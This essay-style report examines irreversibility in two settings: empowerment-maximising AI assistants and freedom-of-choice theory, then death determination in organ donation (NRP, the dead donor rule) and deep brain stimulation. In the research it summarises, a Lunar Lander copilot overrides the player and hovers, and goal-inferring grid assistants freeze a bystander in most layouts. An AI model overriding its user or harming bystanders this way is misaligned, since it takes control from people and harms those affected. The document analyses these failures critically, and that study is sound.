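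Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots, which could override the controls but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment during play would have taken too long, so the researchers instead simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points spread. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the copilot that used this substitute, and in 17% with the other.

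The players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The evidence that the method improved people's results is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them feel in control.

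When $c_{\text{emp}}$ was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A spacecraft in the air can still land in many places, but one on the ground can't go anywhere else, so landing removes the player's options, even though their whole purpose was to let the player land. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't stop them from having a child for that reason.

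### From simulated kitchens to programming

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that works in larger worlds, where Du's substitute does badly. They train neural networks to estimate how much a person's present action changes the states that follow. They tested the resulting assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained on human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 on average. The average was 69.3 with an assistant that acted at random, 39.2 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward, and 5.1 with Du's method. In one run, the new assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. It was following the cook's lead, roughly as the researchers intended.

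This method uses "effective empowerment", which depends on how the person actually behaves, not on the most she could do. That makes it easier to estimate, but I think it is a poor guide for care. Suppose a depressed patient stays in bed every day. Her actions don't vary, so an observer would learn nothing from them, and her effective empowerment is zero. If she lost the use of her legs, it would still be zero. A measure meant to protect her options would therefore not protect them once she stopped using them.

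Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward a person can expect, averaged over the goals she might have. They assume that every state is equally likely to matter to her and that she can eventually reach every state. If she can do so from any state, nothing in her world is irreversible, so the guarantee doesn't cover irreversible changes, where a patient most needs one.

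*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models, training programming assistants to leave important decisions to the programmer instead of simply finishing the task themselves. This training raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192%, to nearly three times the rate with an assistant trained to imitate examples. The researchers also compared their assistant with a strong alternative in a study of 18 people.

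*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same kind of measure to estimate how much control language-model agents themselves have, as a proxy for how capable they are. An assistant could become more empowered in this sense while its user became less so. A company that advertises an "empowering" assistant should therefore be asked whether it measured the user's empowerment or the assistant's.

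### One person's options at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce somebody else's. Yang and colleagues studied this in small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted the assistant as disempowering the bystander if she had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that moved at random.

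| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures give the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. The 96% seems to arise because an assistant that focuses on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop them. When the researchers calculated the user's empowerment, they assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant guided by that calculation had less reason to freeze her.

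Sometimes the assistant did harm by leaving things as they were. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant never moved the box. The assistant caused no loss compared with doing nothing, but it did cause one compared with moving boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. Random action is a strange baseline for a hospital, but measuring against it would at least count the harm to a patient whom nobody lets out of her room.

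The obvious remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that the grid provides no basis for deciding who should have priority.

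A simple sum also ignores how evenly people share the options. If one patient has 4 bits and her roommate has none, the total is the same as if each had 2. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an objective that penalises inequality and risk and considers many possible human goals. They cautiously conclude that pursuing such an objective, without fully maximising it, might be safer than pursuing a direct measure of utility. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out the steps for building such an objective. The designer starts with a person's ability to attain each possible goal, then combines these abilities across goals, people, moments in time and possible futures, and has to choose how to combine them at each step.

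### Three bits with and without walking

Even with one person and no bystanders, the number of bits can stay the same after a serious loss. Suppose a woman with a spinal injury can bring about any one of eight outcomes over the coming year. One is that she walks again. The other seven include going back to her desk job, moving in with her sister and learning Italian. She has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Her care assistant then changes her treatment so that she will never walk again, but adds a television channel to her subscription. Watching that channel replaces walking as the eighth outcome, so she still has 3 bits.

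If the assistant adds two channels, she can reach nine outcomes, so her empowerment is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would make this trade.

Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection when they considered a penalty on lost empowerment. If one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, as when an agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, empowerment can stay the same, so the penalty can be zero. Relative reachability does detect the exchange. The woman has lost one of the nine outcomes on the combined list, so the penalty is 1/9. But the penalty would also be 1/9 if a treatment let her walk again but took away one channel, because the measure doesn't account for how much each loss matters.

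A defender of empowerment could reply that walking should count as several outcomes, since a woman who can walk can go to the park, the shops or a friend's flat upstairs. This is a good reply, because much of the value of walking lies in what it makes possible. But a list that detailed could also include every programme on the new channel, in every order she might watch them. Someone who counts the park and the shops as two outcomes, but two quiz shows as one, has already decided which differences matter to her.

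### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists met this problem 15 years before anyone defined empowerment, when they tried to compare how much freedom of choice people have, given the sets of options open to them. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible axioms and proved that only the rule of counting the options, which they call the "naive principle", satisfies all three.

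Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states the axioms roughly as follows:

1. **Anonymity.** Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

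The injured woman's options show how the proof works. Anonymity implies that {walking} and {television} offer equal freedom. Independence implies that they still do when the desk job is added to both, so {walking, job} and {television, job} offer equal freedom. {job} and {sister} also offer equal freedom by anonymity, so adding television to both shows that {television, job} and {television, sister} do too. {walking, job} therefore offers as much freedom as {television, sister}. The same reasoning shows that any two pairs offer equal freedom, then any two sets of three, and so on.

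The last step is to show that larger sets offer more freedom. By strict monotonicity, {walking, television} offers more freedom than {walking}. Adding the job to both preserves this order, so one set of three offers more freedom than one pair. All sets of three offer equal freedom, as do all pairs, so every set of three offers more than every pair. The same reasoning applies to larger sets.

Counting also satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who ranks sets by counting has to accept them. The same is true of anyone who ranks sets by empowerment in a world without chance, because more reachable states always means more bits, so ranking by empowerment is the same as ranking by the number of reachable states.

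Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find which one matters most. If an extra option need only not reduce freedom, the only new possibility is a useless ranking in which all sets are equal. If, in addition, independence covers only adding options and not removing them, one can also count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. Only giving up anonymity lets walking count for more than a television channel.

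Anonymity is reasonable if we know nothing about the options except that they differ. Foster thinks the theorem is best understood as showing how little one can do with so little information. But a care assistant could learn more by asking the woman what she wants.

### Replies that weigh the options

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that freedom depends on the quality of a person's options, not just their number. In an example Foster bases on Sen's work, one person can choose among three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another among three that are bad, awful and dismal. If freedom is measured by counting options, the two are equally free. Sen instead assesses well-being by what people can really do or be, among the things they value and have reason to value.

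The simplest repair is to give each option a weight and add up the weights. If walking has a weight of 10 and every other option a weight of 1, the woman's options are worth 17 before the exchange and 8 after it. One could instead value a set by its best option alone. That fits someone who knows exactly what she wants, but it implies that she loses no freedom if every other option disappears. In Foster's example, a graduate called Jill wants to be a civil engineer. On this view, she is as free in a society that allows her no other job as in one that lets her choose among many.

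Sen's 1991 proposal uses more of the list without needing exact weights. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if we can pair every option in the second with a different option in the first that is at least as good. In the woman's case, we pair each of the seven unchanged options with itself, and the channel with walking. If walking is better than the channel, she has lost freedom. If she gets two channels instead of one, the rule can't rank the sets, because the new set is larger but lacks walking. With five options in a strict order of preference, the rule can't rank about 15% of all pairs of sets. That seems acceptable, because many of those pairs may have no correct ranking.

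Another way to compare sets is by how diverse their options are. Foster mentions a proposal by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert to look at the options' characteristics and how much they differ. By this measure, a tenth television channel would add almost nothing. The copilot in Lunar Lander used a similar measure, based on how far apart the end points were. Distance is easy to measure for a spacecraft, but there is no obvious distance between learning Italian and living with one's sister. Bad options can also increase diversity. Being able to catch a rare and painful disease would make the woman's possible futures more varied, but nobody would call that a gain in freedom.

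Another approach starts from the fact that people don't always know what they will want. Jill may later prefer teaching to engineering, so keeping both options open is useful. Foster says that one set of options offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. If the person has only one possible preference, this means comparing the best option in each set. If they might have any preference at all, a set is sure to offer more freedom only if it contains everything in the other set plus something else. We then couldn't rank the exchange of walking for a television channel, because someone could conceivably want that channel more than anything else.

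To condemn the exchange, we have to exclude such preferences. Economists such as Robert Sugden do this by asking what a reasonable person might want. This is sensible, but a theory of which wants are reasonable is already a theory of what is valuable.

Kenneth Arrow's 1995 version replaces the list of possible preferences with probabilities. A set of options is then worth the expected value of whatever the person will choose from it, which is the method used in the sterilisation example to value waiting to learn. Foster observes that if every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can lead back to counting them. The proof about effective empowerment rests on a similar assumption, that no state is more likely to matter to the person than any other. That is a claim about what the person wants, and it is false because almost everyone is more likely to want to walk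 than to want another television channel.

### What someone still has to decide

The two exchanges show which judgement about value each method requires.

| Method | Walking for one channel | Walking for two channels | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | No change | Gain | Which outcomes are different enough to count separately |
| Weighted count, as above | Loss, from 17 to 8 | Loss, from 17 to 9 | How much each option is worth |
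| Best option | Loss if walking was the best | Loss if walking was the best | Which option is best |
| Sen's pairing | Loss if walking is better | No ranking if walking is better | The order of the options |
| Diversity | Loss if walking adds more variety | Probably a loss too | Which differences matter |
| Effective freedom | Loss if she might want walking most and would never want television most | The same | Which preferences to consider |

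Counting options requires the least judgment but gives the worst answers. Someone still has to decide which options to list, how far ahead to look, whose options to include and how to trade one person's against another's. The calculation also has to account for the woman's own decisions. If she gives up physiotherapy because it hurts and she would rather spend the year learning Italian, she has closed off an option, but an assistant that hid her Italian books to keep her in physiotherapy would not be protecting her freedom.

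The person herself seems the best source for most of these judgements. I have assumed that she values walking far more than television, which is probably true of most newly injured people. But someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years may care more about a lift at the railway station than about a small chance of walking. If the designers had set the weights, her assistant might concentrate on helping her walk and neglect her need for the lift.

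## Organ donation after circulatory arrest: in what sense death is irreversible

Death takes away every option a person has, so it should be the clearest case of an irreversible change. The dead donor rule, the main ethical rule of transplant surgery, allows surgeons to take vital organs only from people who have died, so they have to know exactly when death has happened. Yet for many donors, a doctor declares death five minutes after the blood stops flowing, when doctors could often still restart the heart if they tried.

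Donation after circulatory arrest used to be unusual in the US. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the country's transplant system, counted 943 such donors in 2010, or 12% of all deceased donors, and 7,283 in 2024, or 43% (OPTN, 2026). The share reached 49.2% in 2025, according to *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)*, a guide from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

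### One donor, minute by minute

Suppose a man has a severe brain injury. Parts of his brain still work, so he isn't brain dead, but his doctors see no prospect of a recovery he would have wanted. His family agrees to stop life support and donate his organs. At 2:00 his doctors take him off the ventilator, and at 2:20 his blood stops circulating. For five minutes nobody touches him. At 2:25 a doctor who has no part in the transplant declares him dead, and surgeons then cool his organs and remove them. Buster, Meltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Transparency and Trust*, note that families sometimes wait longer, up to 90 minutes, and that the patient may still be alive at the end of that time.

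The five-minute wait is meant to rule out autoresuscitation, in which the circulation restarts by itself. *International guideline development for the determination of death* puts the point at which this stops being possible somewhere between two and five minutes after the arrest. Later evidence suggests that two minutes is too short. In *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (2021), Sonny Dhanani and colleagues monitored 631 dying patients. In 14% of those whose recordings they could analyse, the heart briefly resumed some activity after stopping. The longest pause before it did so was 4 minutes 20 seconds, only 40 seconds short of the five-minute wait. US policy used to require a wait without saying how long, and in August 2026 an OPTN committee proposed a minimum of five minutes. According to Buster and colleagues, doctors in Italy and France wait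 closer to 20 minutes.

None of this rules out restarting the man's circulation, which a team could probably have done at 2:25. In *Neither Ethical nor Prudent*, Omelianchuk, Capron and colleagues (2024) point out that resuscitation sometimes restores normal brain function even when it begins more than five minutes after a sudden arrest. Surgeons also transplant hearts from these donors, 348 of them in the US in 2022, according to Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* A heart that later beats in a recipient had clearly not stopped for good. That doesn't prove that the donor was alive, since he had lost the circulation of his blood, and a heart can work again after the person it came from has died.

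### Four meanings of "cannot"

US states base their law on the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which counts a person as dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Nobody has tested the donor's brain, so his death certificate depends on the circulatory criterion, and therefore on what "irreversible" means.

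The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* uses the example of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) to distinguish four possible meanings of "cannot be reversed" here. An ECMO machine draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, so it can restore circulation when the heart has failed. The four meanings give these results for the man who lost his circulation at 2:20.

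| Why nobody "can" restore his circulation | When this becomes true |
|---|---|
| No treatment would work on his body | Some time after 2:25; nobody knows exactly when |
| The hospital lacks the equipment | Sooner in a village hospital than in one with an ECMO machine |
| He or his family refused resuscitation | 2:20, as soon as there is something to reverse |
| Doctors know that it would not help him | 2:20, if "help" means a recovery he would want; much later, if it means getting blood to flow |

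The physiological meaning fits the ordinary idea of death best, because it depends only on the state of the man's body. But doctors can't use it to set a time of death for donation, because by the time they were sure that no machine could restart his circulation, most of his organs would be useless for transplant.

Judging whether death is irreversible by the equipment at hand gives strange results. A man could be dead in a village while another in the same condition is alive in a city, and moving the first man to a better hospital could make him alive again. Making irreversibility depend on the available means was sensible for changes such as sterilisation, but death is also a legal status. It ends a person's rights and makes his wife a widow, and people expect it to depend on his condition rather than on his hospital's resources.

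A patient's refusal of resuscitation limits what doctors may do, but it doesn't determine whether he is dead. If a nurse overlooked the man's refusal and revived him at 2:22, she would have wronged him, but she would not have brought a dead man back to life. Knowing that resuscitation would do him no good doesn't establish death either, because his doctors already knew that at 1:59, when he was plainly alive. Neither reason rules out that his heart might start again by itself at 2:23.

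### The permanence principle

In practice, doctors ask whether circulation will return, not whether it could. Under the permanence principle, which the neurologist James Bernat has long defended, a person is dead once his circulation has stopped, it will not restart by itself, and nobody will restart it. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, from a European conference of transplant specialists, defines "permanent" the same way. Our donor meets this definition at 2:25, when his loss of circulation is permanent but perhaps not yet irreversible.

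Defenders of the principle point out that doctors have always worked this way. When a patient who has refused resuscitation dies on an ordinary ward, a doctor listens for a heartbeat for a few minutes and records the time of death, without waiting until resuscitation would be impossible. Omelianchuk and colleagues, who include Bernat, add that "irreversible" entered the statute as a reminder to rule out conditions that can hide signs of life. On this reading, the law always required permanence, but the drafters worded it poorly.

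There is also a medical argument, made in *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, that a permanent loss of circulation always leads to an irreversible loss of brain function. At 2:25 the man's brain might still be rescuable, but it soon won't be, because no blood will reach it. The declaration of death assumes that the brain will deteriorate in this way, so the paper advises against a method that might interfere with this, which the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre had been developing. The method pumps cold preservation fluid through the body, including the brain, after death. The fluid carries no oxygen to the brain, but the cold slows the damage.

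Critics think the principle confuses the conditions under which doctors may reasonably declare death with the conditions under which someone is dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes versions of this objection to the philosophers Don Marquis and Michael Nair-Collins and to Nolan. Marquis and Nolan hold that whether a person is dead has to depend on what the laws of nature allow, not on anyone's plans.

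An example shows why this objection is serious. Two men lie in neighbouring rooms. Their hearts stopped five minutes ago, and their bodies are in exactly the same condition. Mr Adams refused resuscitation. Mr Brown did not, and a team is on its way to him with an ECMO machine. According to the permanence principle, Adams is dead and Brown is alive. But if the team enters the wrong room and revives Adams, then he wasn't dead at five minutes after all, even though his body at that point was the same either way. It seems odd that the team's later mistake could determine whether he had already died.

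Nair-Collins adds that the people who judge when death has occurred have a conflict of interest. The transplant system needs organs and loses them if doctors wait, so it has a reason to prefer whichever definition gives the earliest time of death. This is a good reason to want arguments for the definition that don't mention organs, though it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

Some philosophers, including John Lizza, reply by defending a notion of irreversibility that openly depends on circumstances. Others deny that there is an exact moment of death. If dying is gradual, like nightfall, doctors have to pick a point along the way, and it is reasonable for them to consider what people care about when they pick it. Bernat himself has acknowledged a gap between the concept of death and the tests doctors use for it. The defence then becomes that finding the true moment of irreversibility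 would do little good for anybody.

The critics seem to be right about what the word means, because permanence depends partly on what happens later, while being dead is supposed to be a fact about the present. But this doesn't mean the donor is worse off. He is unconscious and will not wake up, and he or his family has turned down the only treatment that could change that. Whether he died at 2:25 or 2:45 hardly matters to him, though it greatly affects the surgeons' legal position.

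### A pump that restarts the circulation

This defence of permanence depends on nobody restarting the donor's circulation. Since 1997, some surgeons have done exactly that.

Organs begin to deteriorate as soon as they run out of oxygen, and the heart is especially vulnerable. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons connect the donor to an ECMO machine after a doctor has declared death, and send warm, oxygenated blood through the organs they want. The abdominal version supplies the liver, kidneys and pancreas. The thoracoabdominal version also supplies the chest, and the heart usually begins to beat again by itself, which lets the surgeons check how well it works. In both versions, the surgeons first block the arteries to the brain.

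The benefits appear real. Buster and colleagues report that Royal Papworth Hospital in England carried out 48% more heart transplants by using hearts from donors who died after circulatory arrest, with results comparable to those of transplants from brain-dead donors. In Spain, surgeons could use more livers from older donors, with fewer complications. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 of them die every day, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026).

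The doctor declared the man dead because nobody was going to restart his circulation, but normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) then restarted it with a pump. Omelianchuk and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the declaration. If they are right, the donor is no longer legally dead, and taking his heart would kill him. Bernat, who did much to establish the permanence principle, is among those who think NRP violates it.

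Defenders have offered several ways out, and Omelianchuk and colleagues reply to each.

One defense of normothermic regional perfusion is that the pump only "perfuses" organs and doesn't restore circulation. But circulation serves to perfuse organs, which is why losing it is fatal. Another defense is that nobody intends to revive the donor. The statute doesn't mention intentions, so a donor with blood flowing through his body has circulation, whatever the surgeons' purpose. A third is that the law refers only to spontaneous circulation, which the donor has lost. By that standard, a patient would count as dead during an operation in which surgeons stop her heart and a machine keeps her blood moving. In the thoracoabdominal version of the procedure, the donor's heart also starts beating spontaneously again.

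Some defenders also call resuscitation "medically ineffective" in these donors. If they mean that it wouldn't restore circulation, they are wrong, because the pump restores it. They may instead mean that reviving the man would be inappropriate, which is true, but that is a judgement about what to do for him and doesn't bear on whether he is dead.

### Which circulation has to stop

The best defence of NRP changes the list of features that must stay lost, so that what matters is circulation to the brain. A man whose brain never receives blood again will never think, feel or breathe unaided, even if his liver is working well.

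| Feature | Ordinary donation | Abdominal NRP | Thoracoabdominal NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow somewhere in the body | Permanently lost | Restored | Restored |
| Spontaneous heartbeat | Permanently lost | Permanently lost | Usually restored |
| Blood flow to the brain | Permanently lost | Permanently lost if the block works | Permanently lost if the block works |

NRP is compatible with permanence if the list contains only the last feature, but not if it contains the first. The procedure and the patient are the same either way, so this part of the dispute is about the state description. It is better defined than most such disputes because people can say why the brain might matter more than the abdomen. But the US statute lists circulatory functions without restricting them to the brain, so the brain-based view works better as a proposal for a new law than as a reading of the current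 one.

It also leaves two problems. The first is a lack of evidence. Omelianchuk and colleagues say that nobody has adequately shown that thoracoabdominal NRP completely stops blood flow to the brain, and no one tests these donors for brain death. Buster and colleagues mention proposals for a brief neurological examination to confirm that a donor is dead by both standards, or "doubly dead".

The other problem is that the surgeons now have to make the loss permanent. In ordinary donation, the man's brain dies because no one restores its blood flow. In NRP, blood would reach the brain if the surgeons didn't block the arteries leading to it. Buster and colleagues call blocking them "keeping dead" and describe an experiment on pigs in which the brain became active again when blood reached it after circulatory death. Clamping the arteries prevented this.

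If the block works, the result for the donor is the same, but a definition of death has to do more than describe the result. If "permanent" only means that nobody will undo a change, then someone can make almost any change permanent by preventing its reversal. We wouldn't say that a drowning man was already past saving because someone on the bank had decided to hold back the lifeguard. The donor, unlike the drowning man, has refused rescue, and that refusal, rather than the state of the donor's arteries, seems to be what makes the practice defensible.

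### What the medical bodies decided

In 2021 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, asked US hospitals to pause NRP. Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) quotes the college's reasoning that once circulation is restored, the earlier finding of irreversibility "was apparently inaccurate". The college did not dispute that the patient was dead when the surgeons took his organs, but it thought their actions had caused his brain death. It asked whether it was honest to declare death by one standard and then cause it by another.

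Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method* reports that the heart surgeon Nader Moazami called the college's position deeply flawed. He and his colleagues argued that NRP respects both the dead donor rule and the law, and that it honours donors who wanted to save other people. Ashish Shah, another heart surgeon, stressed that a donor's last wish may go unfulfilled if the organs are too damaged to use. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons supports continued use of NRP, as does the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO), which says in *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that its members may use the method to increase the number of transplants.

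The transplant network's own ethics committee was more cautious. Its white paper, presented to the network's board in *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (McMahon and Fox, 2023), found "serious ethical concerns" that NRP does not comply with the dead donor rule. It said these concerns may be less serious for the abdominal version, and it did not call for a ban. It also said that obtaining more organs could not justify harming a donor, and that families must be told plainly what will happen. When the network invited comments, respondents rated the paper 3.6 out of 5 on average, but members of the general public rated it 2.0. The committee thought the public respondents were probably objecting to NRP itself.

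Australia does not permit normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), while Spain, Italy and France limit it to the abdomen. UK officials paused the thoracoabdominal version because they were not sure that the block on blood flow to the brain always worked. That question is decisive in the UK because its 2008 code of practice defined death as the irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. In January 2025 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges replaced that code with an updated edition of *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death*. According to the law firm Weightmans, the new code has separate bodily, circulatory and neurological criteria, and the neurological one is a permanent loss of brainstem function. "Permanent" has thus replaced "irreversible" even for patients on ventilators whose circulation never stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia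 describes that extension as unsettled, since a patient's brain might be failing for a reason that doctors could treat.

After safety reports in the US, OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) informed hospitals that blood had reached the brain in some verified cases. It described these cases as extremely rare and attributed them to slipped clamps, unusual anatomy or small vessels that bypass the block. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who was the first to report such cases to the federal agency, told NPR that teams had seen signs of life.

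In May 2026 the network's president recommended further precautions in OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*. Surgeons should cut the arteries above the clamp as well as closing them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away before it reaches the brain. They should not give the donor muscle-paralysing drugs, because an attempt to breathe might be the only sign that the block has failed. If a sign of life appears, the team should stop and return the donor to the doctors who were treating him.

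That last instruction is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the declaration of death, because doctors don't resume care for someone who is dead. The network seems to treat the donor as dead while the block works and as a patient again if it fails, so whether he is dead depends on a clamp that surgeons put in place after the declaration.

The network's board approved the first national policy on NRP on 6 November 2026, to take effect on 6 December. NPR reports that the policy calls for both clamping and cutting and recommends against paralysing drugs. Morgan doubts it adds much, since most surgeons already do both. She also objects that the board adopted it as an emergency measure before the public could comment, although the May letter contained a promise of a comment period for any such policy. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency, says NRP is safe if surgeons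 do it properly. The policy may well make NRP safer, but it does not explain in what sense the donor is still dead.

Omelianchuk and colleagues would avoid the question by removing the organs first and connecting them to a pump outside the body, which they say gives results comparable to those of NRP. *Getting out of the box*, an article on the British heart programme, also describes both methods as safe and effective. Buster and colleagues note that NRP may cost less. But if the results are comparable, a modest saving seems a poor reason to restart the circulation of someone a doctor has just declared dead.

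### Pigs, and a boundary that moves

The strict physiological standard that the critics prefer also has a problem, because what is physiologically possible keeps changing. Two experiments at Yale University show how much it has changed.

In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (2019), Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues used the brains of pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected the brains to a system called BrainEx, which pumped a blood substitute through them for six hours. Blood vessels responded to drugs again, the tissue used oxygen and sugar, and individual nerve cells could still fire. The researchers found none of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with awareness. But they had added a drug that dampens nerve activity, so the experiment can't show what such a brain would do without it.

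David Andrijevic, Vrselja, Sestan and colleagues extended the method to the whole body in *Cellular recovery after prolonged warm ischaemia of the whole body* (2022). They stopped the hearts of anaesthetised pigs, left the bodies for an hour, and then ran either their new system, OrganEx, or ordinary ECMO for six hours. Organs including the brain, liver and kidneys had less cell damage with OrganEx than with ECMO, and the heart regained electrical activity and some ability to contract. With ECMO, many smaller blood vessels had collapsed and organs did not receive enough blood.

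Neither experiment brought a pig back to life, but suppose doctors could one day revive people an hour after their hearts stop. If "irreversible" means that the treatment available at the time can't reverse the condition, the moment of death would get later as medicine improved, and of two people in the same condition, one could be dead and the other alive because they lived in different decades. If it means that no treatment allowed by the laws of nature could reverse the condition, nobody today knows how long after an arrest a person is still alive, and some people now in mortuaries might not be dead. Those who reject permanence because it depends on human choices therefore have to accept either that death depends on human inventions or that doctors can't tell when it has happened.

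The experiments also suggest that circulation may be the wrong criterion for death. A good enough pump can circulate fluid through a body long after the person is gone. People fear death because of what happens to the person, and they care about blood flow because the person can't survive without it.

### Everyone dies

Everyone dies eventually, so a treatment or an accident changes only when and how someone dies. This makes death a harder case than it seems for a rule against causing irreversible changes, even though it looks like the simplest one.

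If a care robot's effects were measured against the starting state, it would have a reason to keep a man on the ventilator for as long as possible, even if he had asked his doctors to stop. Measuring against what would have happened without the robot avoids this interference, but a death the robot caused can eventually stop counting as damage. If a robot's mistake kills a woman of 30 who would otherwise have lived to 80, the two futures differ for 50 years. After that, she is dead in both, and the damage disappears from the calculation.

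We therefore have to say how long someone would otherwise have lived before we can say how much she lost by dying. Suppose a man of 50 dies during an operation for an artery that would have burst within a month. He lost a month compared with having no operation, and thirty years compared with a lifespan of 80 years. Both figures are correct. The operation alone took a month from him, and that is the figure that matters in deciding whether the surgeon was wrong to operate. The disease and the operation together took thirty years, which is why his family thinks he died young.

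### Nobody left to judge

Death is the first loss in this report that leaves no one who can say how bad it was. A woman who can't walk can tell her assistant that she would rather have a lift at the railway station, and if a treatment gives her back some movement, she can say whether it is enough.

A count of lost options doesn't express this difference. In the four-state example, relative reachability scored a lasting brain lesion at 2/4 and death at 3/4, as if death differed from the lesion only by one more lost option. But after death, there is no longer anyone to have options.

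Epicurus argued that death harms nobody, because while we exist death is absent, and when it comes we no longer exist. Thomas Nagel gave an influential answer in *Death* (1970), now known as the deprivation account. He argued that death is bad for the person who dies because it deprives her of the good things she would otherwise have had. The victim is the person who was alive, and the size of the loss is the difference between the life she had and the longer one she would have had. It doesn't matter that she never experiences the loss. Someone whose friends betray him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. Nagel also describes an intelligent man whom a brain injury leaves with the mind of a contented baby, and argues that the injury is a terrible misfortune for him even though he doesn't mind his condition.

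The account explains why we regard the death of Keats at 25 as worse than that of Tolstoy at 82. It also meets a challenge from the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that nobody grieves over the endless time before his birth. Nagel replied that a person could have died later than he did, but could hardly have been born much earlier, since anyone born then would have been someone else. This reply is less convincing than the rest of the account, because it isn't obvious that a person's date of birth is essential to who he is.

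To measure a deprivation, we have to judge what life the person would have had and how good it would have been. The account therefore can't replace an evaluation with a count, as relative reachability was meant to do. But it does give sensible results for the organ donor. If he would never have regained consciousness, or only in a condition he would have hated, the extra time on a ventilator would have had little or no value to him, so losing it harmed him very little. He lost still less between 2:25 and the later moment, whenever it came, after which no machine could have revived him.

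But as with sterilisation without consent, the size of the loss can't be all that matters. Surgeons who took his heart at 2:25 against his wishes would wrong him gravely, even though he would lose no more than a willing donor does.

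## Deep brain stimulation: switching off the current and restoring the person

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends an electric current into the brain through electrodes. Doctors use it widely for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers are testing it for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia. In some patients the current also changes mood, desires or judgement. Unlike death, these changes seem easy to undo, because a doctor can switch off the current in an instant. Supporters of DBS worry less about them because they regard the treatment as reversible, whereas the alternative operations destroy part of the brain. Whether they are right depends on what switching off the current restores and who controls the switch.

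### The current and the heated probe

*Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?* (Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb, 2017) describes how a surgeon implants the device. The surgeon maps the patient's brain with a scan and uses a frame to guide the electrodes to within a millimetre of their target. The patient stays awake so that the surgeon can monitor the electrical activity in her brain and check that the electrodes are in the right place. About two weeks later, the surgeon places a battery-powered pulse generator under her collarbone or in her abdomen and connects it to the electrodes. Clinicians then adjust the voltage and frequency to suit her.

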